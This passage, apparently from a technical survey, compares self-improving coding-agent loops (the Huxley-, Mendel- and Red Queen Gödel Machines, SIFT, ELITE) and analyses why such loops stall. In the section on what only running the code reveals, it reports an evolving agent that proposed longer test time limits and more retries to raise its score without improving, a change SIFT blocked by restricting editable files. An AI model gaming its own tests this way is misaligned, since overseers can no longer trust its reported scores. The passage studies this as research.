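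The percentages also depend heavily on the scale. The scale may set 100 per cent at zero loss, which a language model can't reach because text can't be predicted perfectly. On that scale, an agent that lowered the loss from 3.00 to 2.85 would score only 5 per cent, even if 2.85 were close to the practical limit. OpenAI's internal index of research ability gives a very different impression. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 57.9 per cent on it. OpenAI has not published the index's full tasks or weights, so that score is of little use in judging how far models are from self-improvement.

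The benchmark shows rapid progress between models. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a month later, scored 4.8 points more. If GPT-6 Astra did some of the research behind its successor, part of this rise could be an early form of company-level compounding. To find out, someone would have to compare how much GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model each contribute to the same development project with the same resources.

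## Choosing which variant to build on

After each round of tests, a loop has to decide which version to deploy and which version to edit next. In the simple loop, the champion is used for both. A user wants the version that performs best now, but the next edit should start from the version most likely to lead to a better one, even if that version performs worse now. For example, a new memory layout might slow a SAT solver slightly but allow later changes that the old layout ruled out.

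The tree below shows how a loop can miss such a version. Each version attempts the same 20 tasks, and for simplicity the example assumes that luck doesn't affect the scores.

```
A   8/20
├── B  12/20
│   ├── D   9/20
│   └── E   8/20
└── C   9/20
    └── F  11/20
        └── G  14/20
```

The first cycle produces two challengers, B and C, from the starting code A. B becomes the champion, and a loop that edits only the champion discards C. It then edits B to produce D and E, but both score below B, so it edits B again. A loop with an archive can also edit C to produce F, and then edit F to produce G, even though neither C nor F beats B.

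An archive keeps C available, but the loop will edit C only if its selection rule picks it. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) both favour variants with high scores. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the DGM therefore relies on variants that are better at coding also being better at modifying themselves.

### Scoring a version by its descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) judges a version by its descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, who used "clade" for an ancestor and everything descended from it. High-scoring agents sometimes have worse descendants than weaker agents do, which the paper calls the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch.

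The quantity HGM tries to estimate is clade metaproductivity (CMP):

CMP(a) = E[ U(best agent in the clade of a when the search ends) ]

U is the share of tasks that an agent solves, and E is the average over all the ways the search might continue. The "best" agent is the one the search would choose at the end. If the search ended with the tree above, the best agent in B's clade would solve 12 of 20 tasks and the best in C's clade would solve 14, so C was the better version to edit despite its lower score.

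Wang and colleagues prove that knowing CMP exactly would be enough to decide which changes to accept as a Gödel machine would. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that every edit uses one unit of it. Nobody can know CMP exactly, however, because it depends on edits the agents have not yet made.

Each agent edits its own code, so a high CMP may mean that the agent is a good editor or that its code is a good starting point. CMP therefore can't replace the test for compounding, in which different editors work on the same code.

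HGM estimates CMP by pooling every test result in the clade:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Before G exists, B's clade has 29 passes in 60 attempts, or 48 per cent. C's clade has 20 in 40, or 50 per cent, and F alone has 55 per cent. B has the highest individual score, at 60 per cent, but its lower-scoring children reduce its clade's estimate.

An estimate based on few tests may be high by luck, or low by luck. HGM handles this with Thompson sampling, a method that makes uncertain options more likely to get a try. For every version, it draws a random number from a distribution of plausible success rates, and it edits the version with the highest draw:

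draw(a) ~ Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures))

With τ = 1, F's draw beats B's about 70 per cent of the time, so B still gets some edits. HGM sets τ to the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so the draws become less random as the search goes on. With a tenth of the budget left (τ = 10) and the same test results, F's draw would beat B's about 94 per cent of the time.

HGM also decides separately when to edit and when to test. The DGM tests each new version on a batch of tasks straight away, whereas HGM runs one task at a time and can stop testing a version that keeps failing. It creates a new version only when N^0.6 is at least the number of existing versions, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, the tree has about 55 versions with an average of 15 tests each. At the DGM's usual 60 tasks per version, 800 tests would cover only 13 versions.

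To choose the version to deploy, HGM ranks versions by a cautious estimate of their own accuracy (the 1st percentile of the plausible values) and ignores their descendants. The Red Queen Gödel Machine ranks its reviewers in the same way but uses the 5th percentile.

### How well the clade estimate works

Wang and colleagues checked whether each method's guide predicted the best score among a version's descendants. For HGM, they left out the branch containing the best descendant, since including it would make the test circular. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect prediction. In the weighted figures, versions with more test results count more.

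| Method | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

HGM's estimate is the best predictor in every column, though its lead on SWE-bench Verified is small without the weights. The comparison isn't entirely even, because each method's figures seem to come from its own tree. For a version without children, the estimate equals the version's own score, so HGM has to try a few edits to a weak version before the estimate can reflect good descendants.

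All three methods then started from the same agent and had 800 tests each. Times are in allocated CPU-hours, which include hours when a run has reserved a processor but isn't using it.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
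| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The DGM used 2.38 times as many CPU-hours as HGM on SWE-bench Verified and 6.86 times as many on Polyglot. Every method had the same number of tests, so a likely cause of the difference is scheduling, since HGM starts a new edit or test whenever a processor becomes free. HGM's lead in accuracy on SWE-bench Verified was only two tasks out of 60.

Later runs leave HGM's accuracy advantage over the DGM uncertain. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several of HGM's developers, reports three runs of each method on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. HGM averaged 88.3 per cent and the DGM 86.7, a difference of one task, which is about the same as the spread between runs. HGM finished in 15.7 hours and the DGM in 43.2, but HGM was allowed more parallel workers.

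In a larger run with 500 tasks and 8,000 tests, HGM raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. At least part of the gain carried over to 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that the run had not used, where the agent improved from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent. This about matched SWE-agent, a human-designed scaffold, which solved one task fewer with the same model (39.6 per cent).

### Giving the editor more evidence

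HGM chooses which agent to edit, but it still bases each edit on the record of a single failed task. One failure can have many explanations. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, published in August, kept HGM's selection rules and gave the editor more to compare. Their Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) uses records already in the archive, so the comparisons need no extra tests. It makes three kinds of edit:

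- A clonal mutation responds to one failure, as in HGM.
- A reaction-norm mutation compares the same agent's attempts at two tasks, preferably both failures, and looks for a weakness that affects both.
- A cross-lineage hybridisation compares attempts at the same task by agents from two lineages. If one agent succeeded, the other studies that attempt and adapts the useful behaviour to its own code.

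Hybridisation can change which agent the loop builds on. HGM's rule may select an agent that succeeded on a task, but MGM then edits the agent that failed it and adds the result to that agent's lineage. If both agents failed, MGM edits the one with the better record. MGM also favours tasks that some agent has already failed, so that more pairs of agents have a task in common.

Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons help in a simplified model. An agent consists of L switches, each either right or wrong, and a task needs k particular switches to be right. If d switches are wrong, the agent solves a random task with probability:

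((L − d) / L)^k

The paper's simulation uses L = 100 and k = 5, so an agent with 20 wrong switches solves about 33 per cent of tasks. If it fails a task because exactly one of the five switches is wrong, an editor given only that failure has a one-in-five chance of picking the faulty switch.

If the same fault caused a second failure, the editor can focus on the switches that both tasks need. There are on average 1 + 4²/99, or about 1.16, of these, so the chance of finding the fault rises to at least 86 per cent. If comparing a single failure with another agent's successful attempt rules out two of the four harmless switches, the chance rises from one in five to one in three.

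The proof relies on an additive model of fitness, in which every switch has one right setting regardless of the others, so each repair brings the agent one step closer to the ideal. Real changes can interact, as the evolved parts of ABC did. For example, one agent might read full test logs and retry a command after certain error messages, while another reads only short summaries. Comparing the two might lead to copying the retry rule into the second agent, but the rule will never take effect there if the summaries leave out those messages.

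When changes interact like this, the number of wrong settings no longer measures how far an agent is from the best one. A repair that helps in one lineage can do nothing or cause harm in another, and reaching a better agent may require building worse ones first. A successful attempt is also weaker evidence about any single feature, because it may have depended on several together.

The proof also requires that the two failures share a cause and that the language model can use the comparison. The paper's simulation doesn't test this, because the researchers chose how much more often the new edits would succeed. When they set the advantage to zero, MGM did no better than HGM.

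With real agents, MGM scored higher than HGM on both benchmarks. Both systems used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had 200 tests and made 24 edits. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised the starting agent's score from 68.3 to 73.3 per cent, and MGM raised it to 78.3 per cent, a lead of three tasks. On a Polyglot subset of about the same size, HGM raised the score from 50.8 to 77.9 per cent, and MGM raised it to 93.2 per cent.

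The agents that evolved on Polyglot then attempted other benchmarks without further changes. On a subset of SWE-bench Pro, MGM's agent solved 26.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 16.7 for the starting agent and 13.3 for HGM's. On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, MGM's agent solved 55.0 per cent, compared with 41.7 for the starting agent and 43.3 for HGM's. These results are better evidence than the Polyglot scores because neither system had used those tasks for selection.

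It is less clear which kind of edit helped. Without hybridisation, MGM scored 74.6 per cent on Polyglot, lower than HGM, which has neither edit. Without reaction-norm mutation, it scored 79.7, only slightly higher than HGM. The large gain appeared only when both were available. The two edits may work well together, or the full run may have been lucky. Liu and colleagues don't report the spread between repeated searches, which would help distinguish the two.

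### Comparing patches before testing them

Testing a new agent costs far more than writing it. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), an edit cost $0.12, while testing the result on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost $6.00 and took 2.6 CPU-hours. Their system, SIFT, first asks a language model to compare the new agent with existing ones. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, roughly a fourteenth of the price of the test.

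Each new version must pass a quick check on four tasks. The judge then compares its source files with those of up to ten leading versions, one pair at a time, and picks the version it rates more likely to perform well. The judge is not given any benchmark tasks or results. Meanwhile, SIFT can edit the new version. A queue sends the most promising versions to the 50-task test first. The full benchmark of 225 tasks is for the final evaluation.

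To turn the judge's choices into a ranking, SIFT uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each version i a positive strength θᵢ:

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

The system fits the strengths by repeating this update until they stop changing:

θᵢ ← Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼ + λ) / Σⱼ [ (Wᵢⱼ + Wⱼᵢ + 2λ) / (θᵢ + θⱼ) ]

Wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, and both sums run over all the other versions. The constant λ adds the same number of imaginary wins to each side of every pair. Without it, a version that had never lost would get infinite strength. After each update, SIFT rescales the strengths so they average 1.

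Suppose X beat Y once, Y beat Z once, and the judge never compared X with Z. With λ = 1 and all strengths starting at 1, the first update gives X a strength of 3/(3/2 + 2/2) = 1.2. Y stays at 1.0 and Z falls to 0.8. After further updates, the strengths settle at about 1.30, 0.97 and 0.73. The model therefore ranks X first and gives it a 64 per cent chance of beating Z.

SIFT chooses the next version to edit at random, with these weights:

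weight = e^−(judge rank + accuracy rank) / (1 + number of earlier edits)

Ranks start at 0 for the best version, and an untested version takes its parent's accuracy. A version ranked first by the judge and third on the tests has a weight of 0.135 if SIFT has never edited it. One ranked second by the judge and first on the tests has a weight of 0.123 if SIFT has edited it twice. In one run, the version the judge ranked first was less accurate than several others, but its child got the highest score of the run.

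SIFT's best agent scored 31.1 per cent on all 225 Polyglot tasks, with Qwen3-Coder-30B solving the tasks and a larger Qwen model as the judge. The search took 224 CPU-hours and cost $34.30. Fu and colleagues compare this with HGM, which scored 30.5 per cent in 347 CPU-hours, and the DGM, which scored 27.1 per cent and took ten times as long as SIFT. SIFT's agent solved only about one more task than HGM's. The baseline figures match those in the HGM paper, so the baseline searches probably ran on different machines from SIFT's. A second SIFT search, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, reached 32.0 per cent.

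Much of the speed comes from editing and testing in parallel, which SIFT could do without a judge. The judge also seems to improve the choice of edits. With o3-mini, SIFT reached 35.1 per cent using GPT-5.4 as the judge and 29.8 per cent with no judge. Three more runs with a judge scored between 32.0 and 35.6 per cent. Using the weaker GPT-5-mini as the judge gave 31.6 per cent, so part of the benefit may come from giving a weak agent access to a stronger model's knowledge.

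Fu and colleagues criticise HGM for testing versions on different random tasks, since a version can score well because it received easy ones. SIFT gives every version the same 50 tasks, but this fixed set brings back the winner's curse. In the search with the Qwen judge, the best score on those tasks rose 22 points, from 16 to 38 per cent, while the gain on the full benchmark was 11 points.

The judge also helped choose which agent to deploy. In a search on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the version with the best search score solved 19 of 50 tasks, and the judge's choice solved 18. The researchers then ran both on all 89 tasks three times. The judge's choice averaged 36.7 per cent. The top scorer averaged 28.1 per cent, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2. This was only one search, but it shows that a one-task lead is weak evidence that one agent is better.

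### Merging changes instead of choosing a winner

HGM, MGM and SIFT all select a whole version, so a good change can disappear along with the bad ones beside it. ELITE, which Ren and colleagues introduced in November 2026, builds each new version from parts of several others. It uses no benchmark results while it searches. Each generation has these steps:

1. The agent reads its own source code and proposes seven different improvements.
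2. It implements each one separately, starting from the same parent.
3. A gate checks that each result compiles, loads its tools and changes only permitted files.
4. An integrating agent reads summaries of the valid changes, studies the most promising ones in full, and writes a new version that combines the compatible parts.
5. If the new version passes the gate and some short test runs of its main functions, it replaces the parent. Otherwise, the parent stays.

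In one generation, an edit made the shell tool report the exit code, a number that shows whether a command failed. Another edit let the tool read output continuously. In a test with a command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed, the version with exit codes timed out, and the version with continuous reading returned every line but no exit code. The merged version returned both, so choosing only one edit would have lost the other's improvement.

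Ren and colleagues evolved agents with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then tested them on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 50 from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from Polyglot. DGM, HGM and evaluation-based selection used the SWE-bench Pro tasks during the search. The two selection variants keep ELITE's seven separate edits but continue from one of them instead of merging them.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
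|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Evaluation-based selection | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Selection by a SIFT-style judge | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |
| ELITE without gates | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The DGM, HGM, ELITE and no-gates rows are averages over three searches. The computing budgets were not equal. ELITE took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, compared with $30 for HGM and $45 for the DGM.

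The DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on SWE-bench Pro but almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. Overfitting to the selection tasks is one explanation, but it can't fully account for the gains on SWE-bench Pro, because ELITE gained nearly as much there without using the results. The starting scaffold may also have had faults that mattered most on that benchmark.

In each generation, evaluation-based selection tested the seven edits on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and continued from the highest scorer. It beat ELITE by 6.1 points on SWE-bench Pro but scored 3.3 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 7.3 lower on Polyglot. Those losses are about two tasks and four tasks, respectively, and evaluation-based selection was run only once. ELITE clearly used fewer resources, but more runs are needed to confirm its advantage on new tasks.

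A test with a stronger model suggests that ELITE can also improve agents that start out strong. With Claude Opus 5.5 and mini-swe-agent, a human-designed scaffold, it raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent, on SWE-bench Verified from 70 to 78 per cent, and on Polyglot from 72 to 78 per cent.

### One lineage or an archive

ELITE keeps only one lineage but nearly matched two systems with archives on SWE-bench Pro. Evaluation-based selection, which also continues from a single version, beat both of those systems. These results qualify the DGM's ablation, in which the search without an archive did worse. That search made only one edit at a time, whereas trying seven edits from the same parent makes it less likely that all of them are poor.

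Archives may still be necessary despite this result. Evaluation-based selection could use up to 2,100 tests over ten generations, while the DGM and HGM used about 800. Its high score also came from a benchmark that included the tasks used for selection. An archive matters more when each cycle allows only one or two edits, or when a useful change temporarily lowers performance.

Git already keeps old versions, so storing them takes almost no extra space. The extra work is in editing and testing versions other than the champion. A loop can limit this work by building mainly on the champion and returning to older versions when several of the champion's children score poorly. HGM's random draws have roughly this effect. Ren and colleagues suggest adding an archive to ELITE, because its gates can accept a merged version that is worse than the parent. This happened twice in the run they analysed,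 although the score still rose from 60.0 to 86.7 per cent.

### What only running the code reveals

Inspection can miss a serious failure. Of the agents produced by the first seven edits in that run, six solved between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and one solved 3.3 per cent. The gate wasn't designed to find such a failure. It rejected seven edits during the run, six because of false alarms from a type check and one for changing a file outside the permitted area. The merged version scored 81.7 per cent, so the integrating agent avoided the problem this time.

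The SIFT-style judge in Ren and colleagues' experiment did worse. It led the search to an agent that solved 46 per cent of the Polyglot tasks, down from 64 per cent at the start, although it improved on both versions of SWE-bench. A single judgement of overall quality can hide this kind of tradeoff. Source code also doesn't show how a language model will respond to a new prompt, how often it will call a new tool, or whether it will run out of time.

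Judges also have biases. Fu and colleagues found that their judge preferred cautious changes over added machinery. It ranked one agent above another because the second might put an edit in the wrong place without warning, but the second scored slightly higher in repeated tests (53.8 per cent against 50.4). On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5's ranking of 20 agents agreed fairly well with their true scores, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Among the five agents it ranked highest, however, it ordered only half the pairs correctly.

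Reading the code can still reveal faults that don't show up in the score. The judge noticed two problems in the Terminal-Bench agent with the highest search score. Its new feature for checking its own work was switched off by default, and its shell tool was described as preserving state between commands but started a new shell each time. In the Polyglot runs, an agent proposed longer time limits and more retries in the test code, which could have raised the score without improving the agent. SIFT blocked these changes by restricting which files the agent could edit.

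Without gates, all three of ELITE's scores fell below those of the starting agent, which shows that even a search that doesn't use benchmark scores has to run the code. Compiling a program, loading its tools and trying a few commands takes little time and catches faults that make an agent unusable.

A few benchmark tasks can catch many of the remaining failures. On ten tasks, the agent with ELITE's broken edit would probably have solved none or one, while the other six would have solved about eight each. Testing all seven takes 70 attempts. Small tests are much less useful for choosing among the six good edits. Reliably distinguishing an agent with 80 per cent accuracy from one with 83 per cent would require testing each on about 2,600 tasks, if their results were independent. For differences that small, a judge's opinion may be the only practical guide to what to edit next, but it is weak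 evidence for deciding what to deploy.

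## Why loops stall

A loop's gains usually become rarer as it runs, whichever version it builds on. SATLUTION's score improved fastest in the first five to ten cycles, and some loops run for hundreds of cycles without a promotion. Such a plateau has at least four possible causes, each with a different remedy, so it is worth testing for the cause before paying for more cycles.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
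|---|---|---|
| No better program is within reach | Start fresh runs with other methods, and run a tuner on the champion's numeric settings | They all end at about the same score |
| The agent repeats itself | Compare every challenger, including the rejected ones, with all earlier versions | Most challengers repeat old code or change only its details |
| The champion anchors proposals | Give the same agent a different starting program, or hide the champion and the log from it | The new proposals beat the champion |
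| The benchmark no longer separates versions | Score recent champions and rejected challengers on new tasks | The ranking changes, or higher scores bring no gain on the new tasks |

The causes can also occur together. An agent that always starts from the same champion, for example, has more opportunity to repeat itself.

### No better program within reach

How far a loop can improve the code depends on the model, the code it may change and how people have set up the problem. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) used three search methods to look for a better bound in the uncertainty inequality, a mathematical problem. With a budget of $20 each, all three methods ended at 0.3521, where lower is better. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three reached 0.3482 on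 the same budget. More cycles in the old set-up would probably have achieved little. In a codebase, the equivalent might be giving the agent access to more files. AutoModSAT, for example, missed a large gain because it had no access to two preprocessing switches.

Often, though, a loop stops improving while small changes could still produce a better program. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems: OpenEvolve (an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve), ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA. Each run had 100 iterations on a mathematics task or a programming-contest problem. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of mathematics runs, had a language model pick a few numeric constants in each, and gave a standard tuner 24 evaluations to adjust them.

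The tuner improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 of them, the researchers compared the tuned score with the best score of the whole run, and the tuned program matched or beat it in 13 cases. In one run, the agent reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program from the same run gave 0.886. Much of the late search on these tasks was therefore slow parameter tuning, which supports the objection that critics raised against autoresearch. Tuning the champion of a stalled loop also takes little compute, and if two dozen tuner evaluations improve it, better programs still existed when the loop stalled.

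Another way to test a stalled loop is to run a second method from the same starting code. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvolve a solver for cutting glass sheets with little waste, derived from the winner of a 2018 industrial competition. After 50 evaluations, OpenEvolve had not improved on it. A coding agent with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reduced the waste on held-out problems from 5.34 to 5.30 per cent, and an agent with another model, Kimi K3, reduced it to 5.19 per cent. These gains are small, but they show that the solver could still be improved. Each method had only one development run, so OpenEvolve's result may also have been bad luck.

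### Agents that repeat themselves

Pelleriti and colleagues also checked how much of the added code was new by comparing each edit's added lines with lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. In the median run, about 30 per cent of added lines matched a deleted one, typically one deleted five iterations earlier.

In one OpenEvolve run, the agent repeatedly reversed its own edit. The program used simulated annealing, a search method that accepts fewer bad moves as a "temperature" falls. The agent replaced `cooling_rate = 0.99992` with `0.99988`, restored the old line a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again. Each change required an evaluation, but the later ones tried a value the run had already tested, though other parts of the program might have changed in between.

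The share of repeated lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. This could happen even if the agents didn't become more repetitive, because the stock of deleted lines grows during a run, making a match more likely. The 30 per cent figure may also overstate exact repetition. The main text describes it as counting only identical lines, but according to an appendix it also includes changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ only in their numbers. Restoring a deleted line can also be the right choice, for instance if deleting it did harm.

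Repetition occurred in almost every run, including successful ones, so 30 per cent repetition doesn't by itself explain a stall. Challengers that repeat whole rejected versions are a clearer sign of a stall. A loop can catch these before running the benchmark by comparing each challenger with the versions in its log, which takes almost no compute.

Changes to numbers were the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to help. The odds of a higher score were about 1.6 times as high when an edit made the code more efficient or replaced a core algorithm. The format of the edits also affected how often numbers were changed. On one contest problem, lines in which only the numbers were new made up 20 per cent of the code that DeepSeek's reasoning model changed when it wrote partial edits, but only 2 per cent when it rewrote the whole program.

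#### Mutation without selection

In these runs, the score influenced which programs the agent saw next. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed that influence to study the language model's own tendencies. They gave a model a short program for steering a robot-like agent around a grid and asked it for a changed version. Each later step started from the previous version, regardless of quality, and each chain ran for 300 steps. They ran 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs.

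Most chains produced new programs for the first 50 to 100 steps and then mostly returned to old ones. In 71 per cent of chains, the model wrote fewer than 100 different programs. To compare structure, Gurkan and colleagues reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the conditions and loops but ignores details such as whether the agent turns left or right. They found fewer than 20 different skeletons in 87 per cent of chains. A random mutation rule without a language model produced about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain, so the small programming language was not the limiting factor.

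To see how the chains repeated, the researchers drew each different program as a point and each change as an arrow. A short chain might look like this:

```
A → B → C → B → C → D → B
```

It has six changes but only four different programs. Its arrows form two loops, one of length 2 (B → C → B) and one of length 3 (B → C → D → B). An edit that only swaps a left turn for a right turn leaves the skeleton unchanged, so it is a loop of length 1 between skeletons.

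The experiment used 30 chains for each of four instructions. Loops between programs averaged 3.4 to 5.6 steps, depending on the instruction. For two of the instructions, nearly all loops between skeletons had length 1, so the model was changing details within one structure. In one chain, the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two programs.

Selection can hide this behaviour. If scores are repeatable, the champion can never return to an earlier program under the keep-if-better rule, so the list of champions contains no loops even if the agent proposes the same three bad edits for a hundred cycles. The repeats appear only among the rejected challengers, where they look like ordinary failures, so the test in the table has to include rejected versions. Selection might also push a model out of its usual patterns, but an experiment without selection can't show how often that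 happens.

A real coding agent should repeat itself less than the model did in these chains. The model had only the current program to work from, whereas an agent with a log can read what it has already tried. The chains also used a much simpler language than Python or C. However, the systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied included earlier programs and results in the prompt and still reproduced old code.

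The wording of the instruction had a large effect. Chains averaged 269 programs and 140 skeletons when it asked for "exploratory modifications", but only 52 programs and 1.7 skeletons when it asked for "a small mutation". The model mattered too. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 different programs and Claude Sonnet 4 as few as six, although each combination of model and instruction had only one chain. If an agent keeps repeating itself, the loop may therefore need only a different prompt or model. Similar wordings sometimes gave very different results, so it is safer to test a new prompt on a short chain first.

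### Champions that anchor proposals

An agent with plenty of ideas can still stall if each proposal has to start from an unpromising champion. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) ran the same search ten times on each of three geometry tasks. In each run of 512 model calls, the small model Qwen3-8B received the best program so far and wrote a new version, which replaced the old one only if it scored higher.

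One task was to place 16 points so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible relative to the farthest pair. A score of 1 equals the best published result. Two of the runs went as follows:

- Run 1 made four promotions in its first 19 calls. The last was a short formula that puts five points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one, and it scored 0.960.
- Run 10 made five promotions in its first eight calls. All five programs used a numerical optimiser from SciPy, a Python library, and the last scored 0.675. The run made no promotion in the remaining 504 calls.

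Run 10's optimiser settled on a layout in which one pair of points was much too close together, and further edits to the same kind of program did no better. The loop would have promoted run 1's formula if the model had written it at any point. The formula was well within the model's ability, because 512 independent attempts from the original starting program reached an average best score of 0.944. The early champion seems to have kept run 10 from finding solutions that the same model often found without it.

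A long stall isn't always permanent. In a circle-packing run, the model wrote layouts by hand for 437 calls, and its score had been stuck at 0.82 for the last 110. It then tried SciPy for the first time, and the score jumped to 0.98. Run 10 had got stuck using the same library, so a general rule for or against SciPy would not have helped both runs.

The reasons for rejection can be more informative than the score. The third task was the Heilbronn problem, in which 11 points must be placed inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. In one run, 465 of the last 466 challengers scored zero because they had inherited a weak rule for keeping points inside the triangle and placed some outside it. On a chart, this run looks the same as run 10, but here the agent needed to fix a fault in the champion's code.

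#### Depth, breadth and parallel runs

A loop can divide its model calls between depth and breadth. If it makes T rounds of N proposals each, the total is:

C = T · N

With one round (T = 1), all proposals start from the original program and the loop keeps the best one. With one proposal per round (N = 1), each proposal builds on the best program so far, as in runs 1 and 10. More proposals per round give the model more chances to find a good approach, and more rounds give it more chances to refine one.

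Xing and colleagues tested different splits of 512 calls with eight combinations of model and task. The best split was clearly better than independent attempts in three of the eight, while the difference in the other five could be due to chance. The largest gain was on the Heilbronn problem, where Qwen3-8B's average rose from 0.339 to 0.672. A balanced split worked best on the 16-point task, but many splits worked about equally well for circle packing, so a user can't know the right split for a new task in advance.

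The researchers therefore ran ten searches side by side and used a bandit rule, which favours the more successful options, to choose which search got the next call. The total remained 512 calls.

Thompson sampling, which HGM uses to choose versions, averaged 0.886 over the eight combinations. Random allocation of calls among ten searches averaged 0.835, and a single search averaged 0.817. But the whole advantage over random allocation came from the two combinations involving the Heilbronn problem, where the standard errors were 0.17 and 0.21. In the other six, random allocation did slightly better on average. Running several searches is a sensible protection against a bad early champion, but the evidence for dividing calls between them adaptively rather than at random is weak.

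Better allocation also couldn't make up for a weak model. On the Heilbronn problem, Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.44 with Thompson sampling, while Qwen3-8B reached 0.87. These results all come from small models and short programs. In a large codebase, each search would also need its own benchmark runs.

#### When the history misleads the model

The champion is only part of what an agent reads. The prompt may also include earlier attempts and the model's own explanations of them. Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents*, argue that this history can make a good program less likely. Let A* be the best program. Bayes' rule gives:

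P(A* | task, history) / P(A* | task) = P(history | task, A*) / P(history | task)

The left side is the factor by which the history changes the model's chance of writing A*. The right side is the probability of the history given A*, divided by its overall probability. If the history conflicts with A*, this ratio is below 1.

Suppose the agent is designing a step-size schedule, and the best one, A*, raises the step size before lowering it. The history contains ten schedules that only lower it, with explanations of why raising it would be a mistake. If such a history is a quarter as likely to appear alongside A* as it is in general, the chance that the model writes A* falls from, say, 1 in 100 to 1 in 400. The model then probably writes another schedule that only lowers the step size, which joins the history and may reduce the chance further.

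The equation holds for any history, and useful feedback makes the ratio greater than 1, so the equation alone doesn't show that history is harmful. The argument works only if the history is misleading and the model combines its probabilities consistently, which real language models may not do. The measured scores in the history could also show the model that its explanation was wrong. Lu and colleagues present the effect as a hypothesis.

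Their own results are mixed. They had Qwen3-8B design step-size schedules for software that places components on a chip, and tested the schedules on 16 chips. After 16 attempts per chip, asking the model afresh each time, without showing it earlier attempts, beat OpenEvolve on nine chips and lost on seven. It beat ShinkaEvolve on 11 and lost on five. Seeing earlier attempts did not clearly help this small model in a specialised field, but the evidence that it hurt is not strong.

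Their remedy is to update the model by training it on the best programs it has written. It can then propose similar programs without having to read the old ones in the prompt. The supporting argument concerns the current program and a slightly different neighbour. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the current program by at least ε, and the log-probabilities of the two programs never differ by more than δ, either before or after training. Then:

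neighbour after ≥ current after − δ ≥ current before + ε − δ ≥ neighbour before + ε − 2δ

With ε = 3 and δ = 1, the neighbour becomes at least e (about 2.7) times as likely. If δ rises to 2, the guarantee disappears. The argument also assumes that a chain of such neighbours leads to a much better program. It doesn't prove that the chain exists or that the loop will find it.

Lu and colleagues trained the model on four chips and tested it on all 16. Its best schedules shortened the estimated wiring by an average of 1.5 per cent compared with the software's default settings, and by 1.3 per cent on the 12 chips it had not trained on. GPT-5.5, without extra training, shortened it by 1.6 per cent on both sets of chips. On four GPU kernels, the trained model averaged an 8.3-fold speedup over PyTorch, the same as GPT-5.5, while the untrained Qwen model averaged 5.9-fold.

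Training brought a small model up to the level of a much larger one, but it is unclear whether it would help a frontier agent that has stalled. Most users can't retrain a frontier model, but they can test the hypothesis directly by asking for some challengers without showing the agent the history.

#### Starting from scratch

A loop can also stall because it stays too close to the program it started from. Lv and colleagues had agents either improve a supplied solver or write one from scratch, then tested both kinds of solver on held-out problems. The table gives the best result of any agent, and lower values are better.

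| Problem | Supplied solver | Improved by an agent | Written from scratch |
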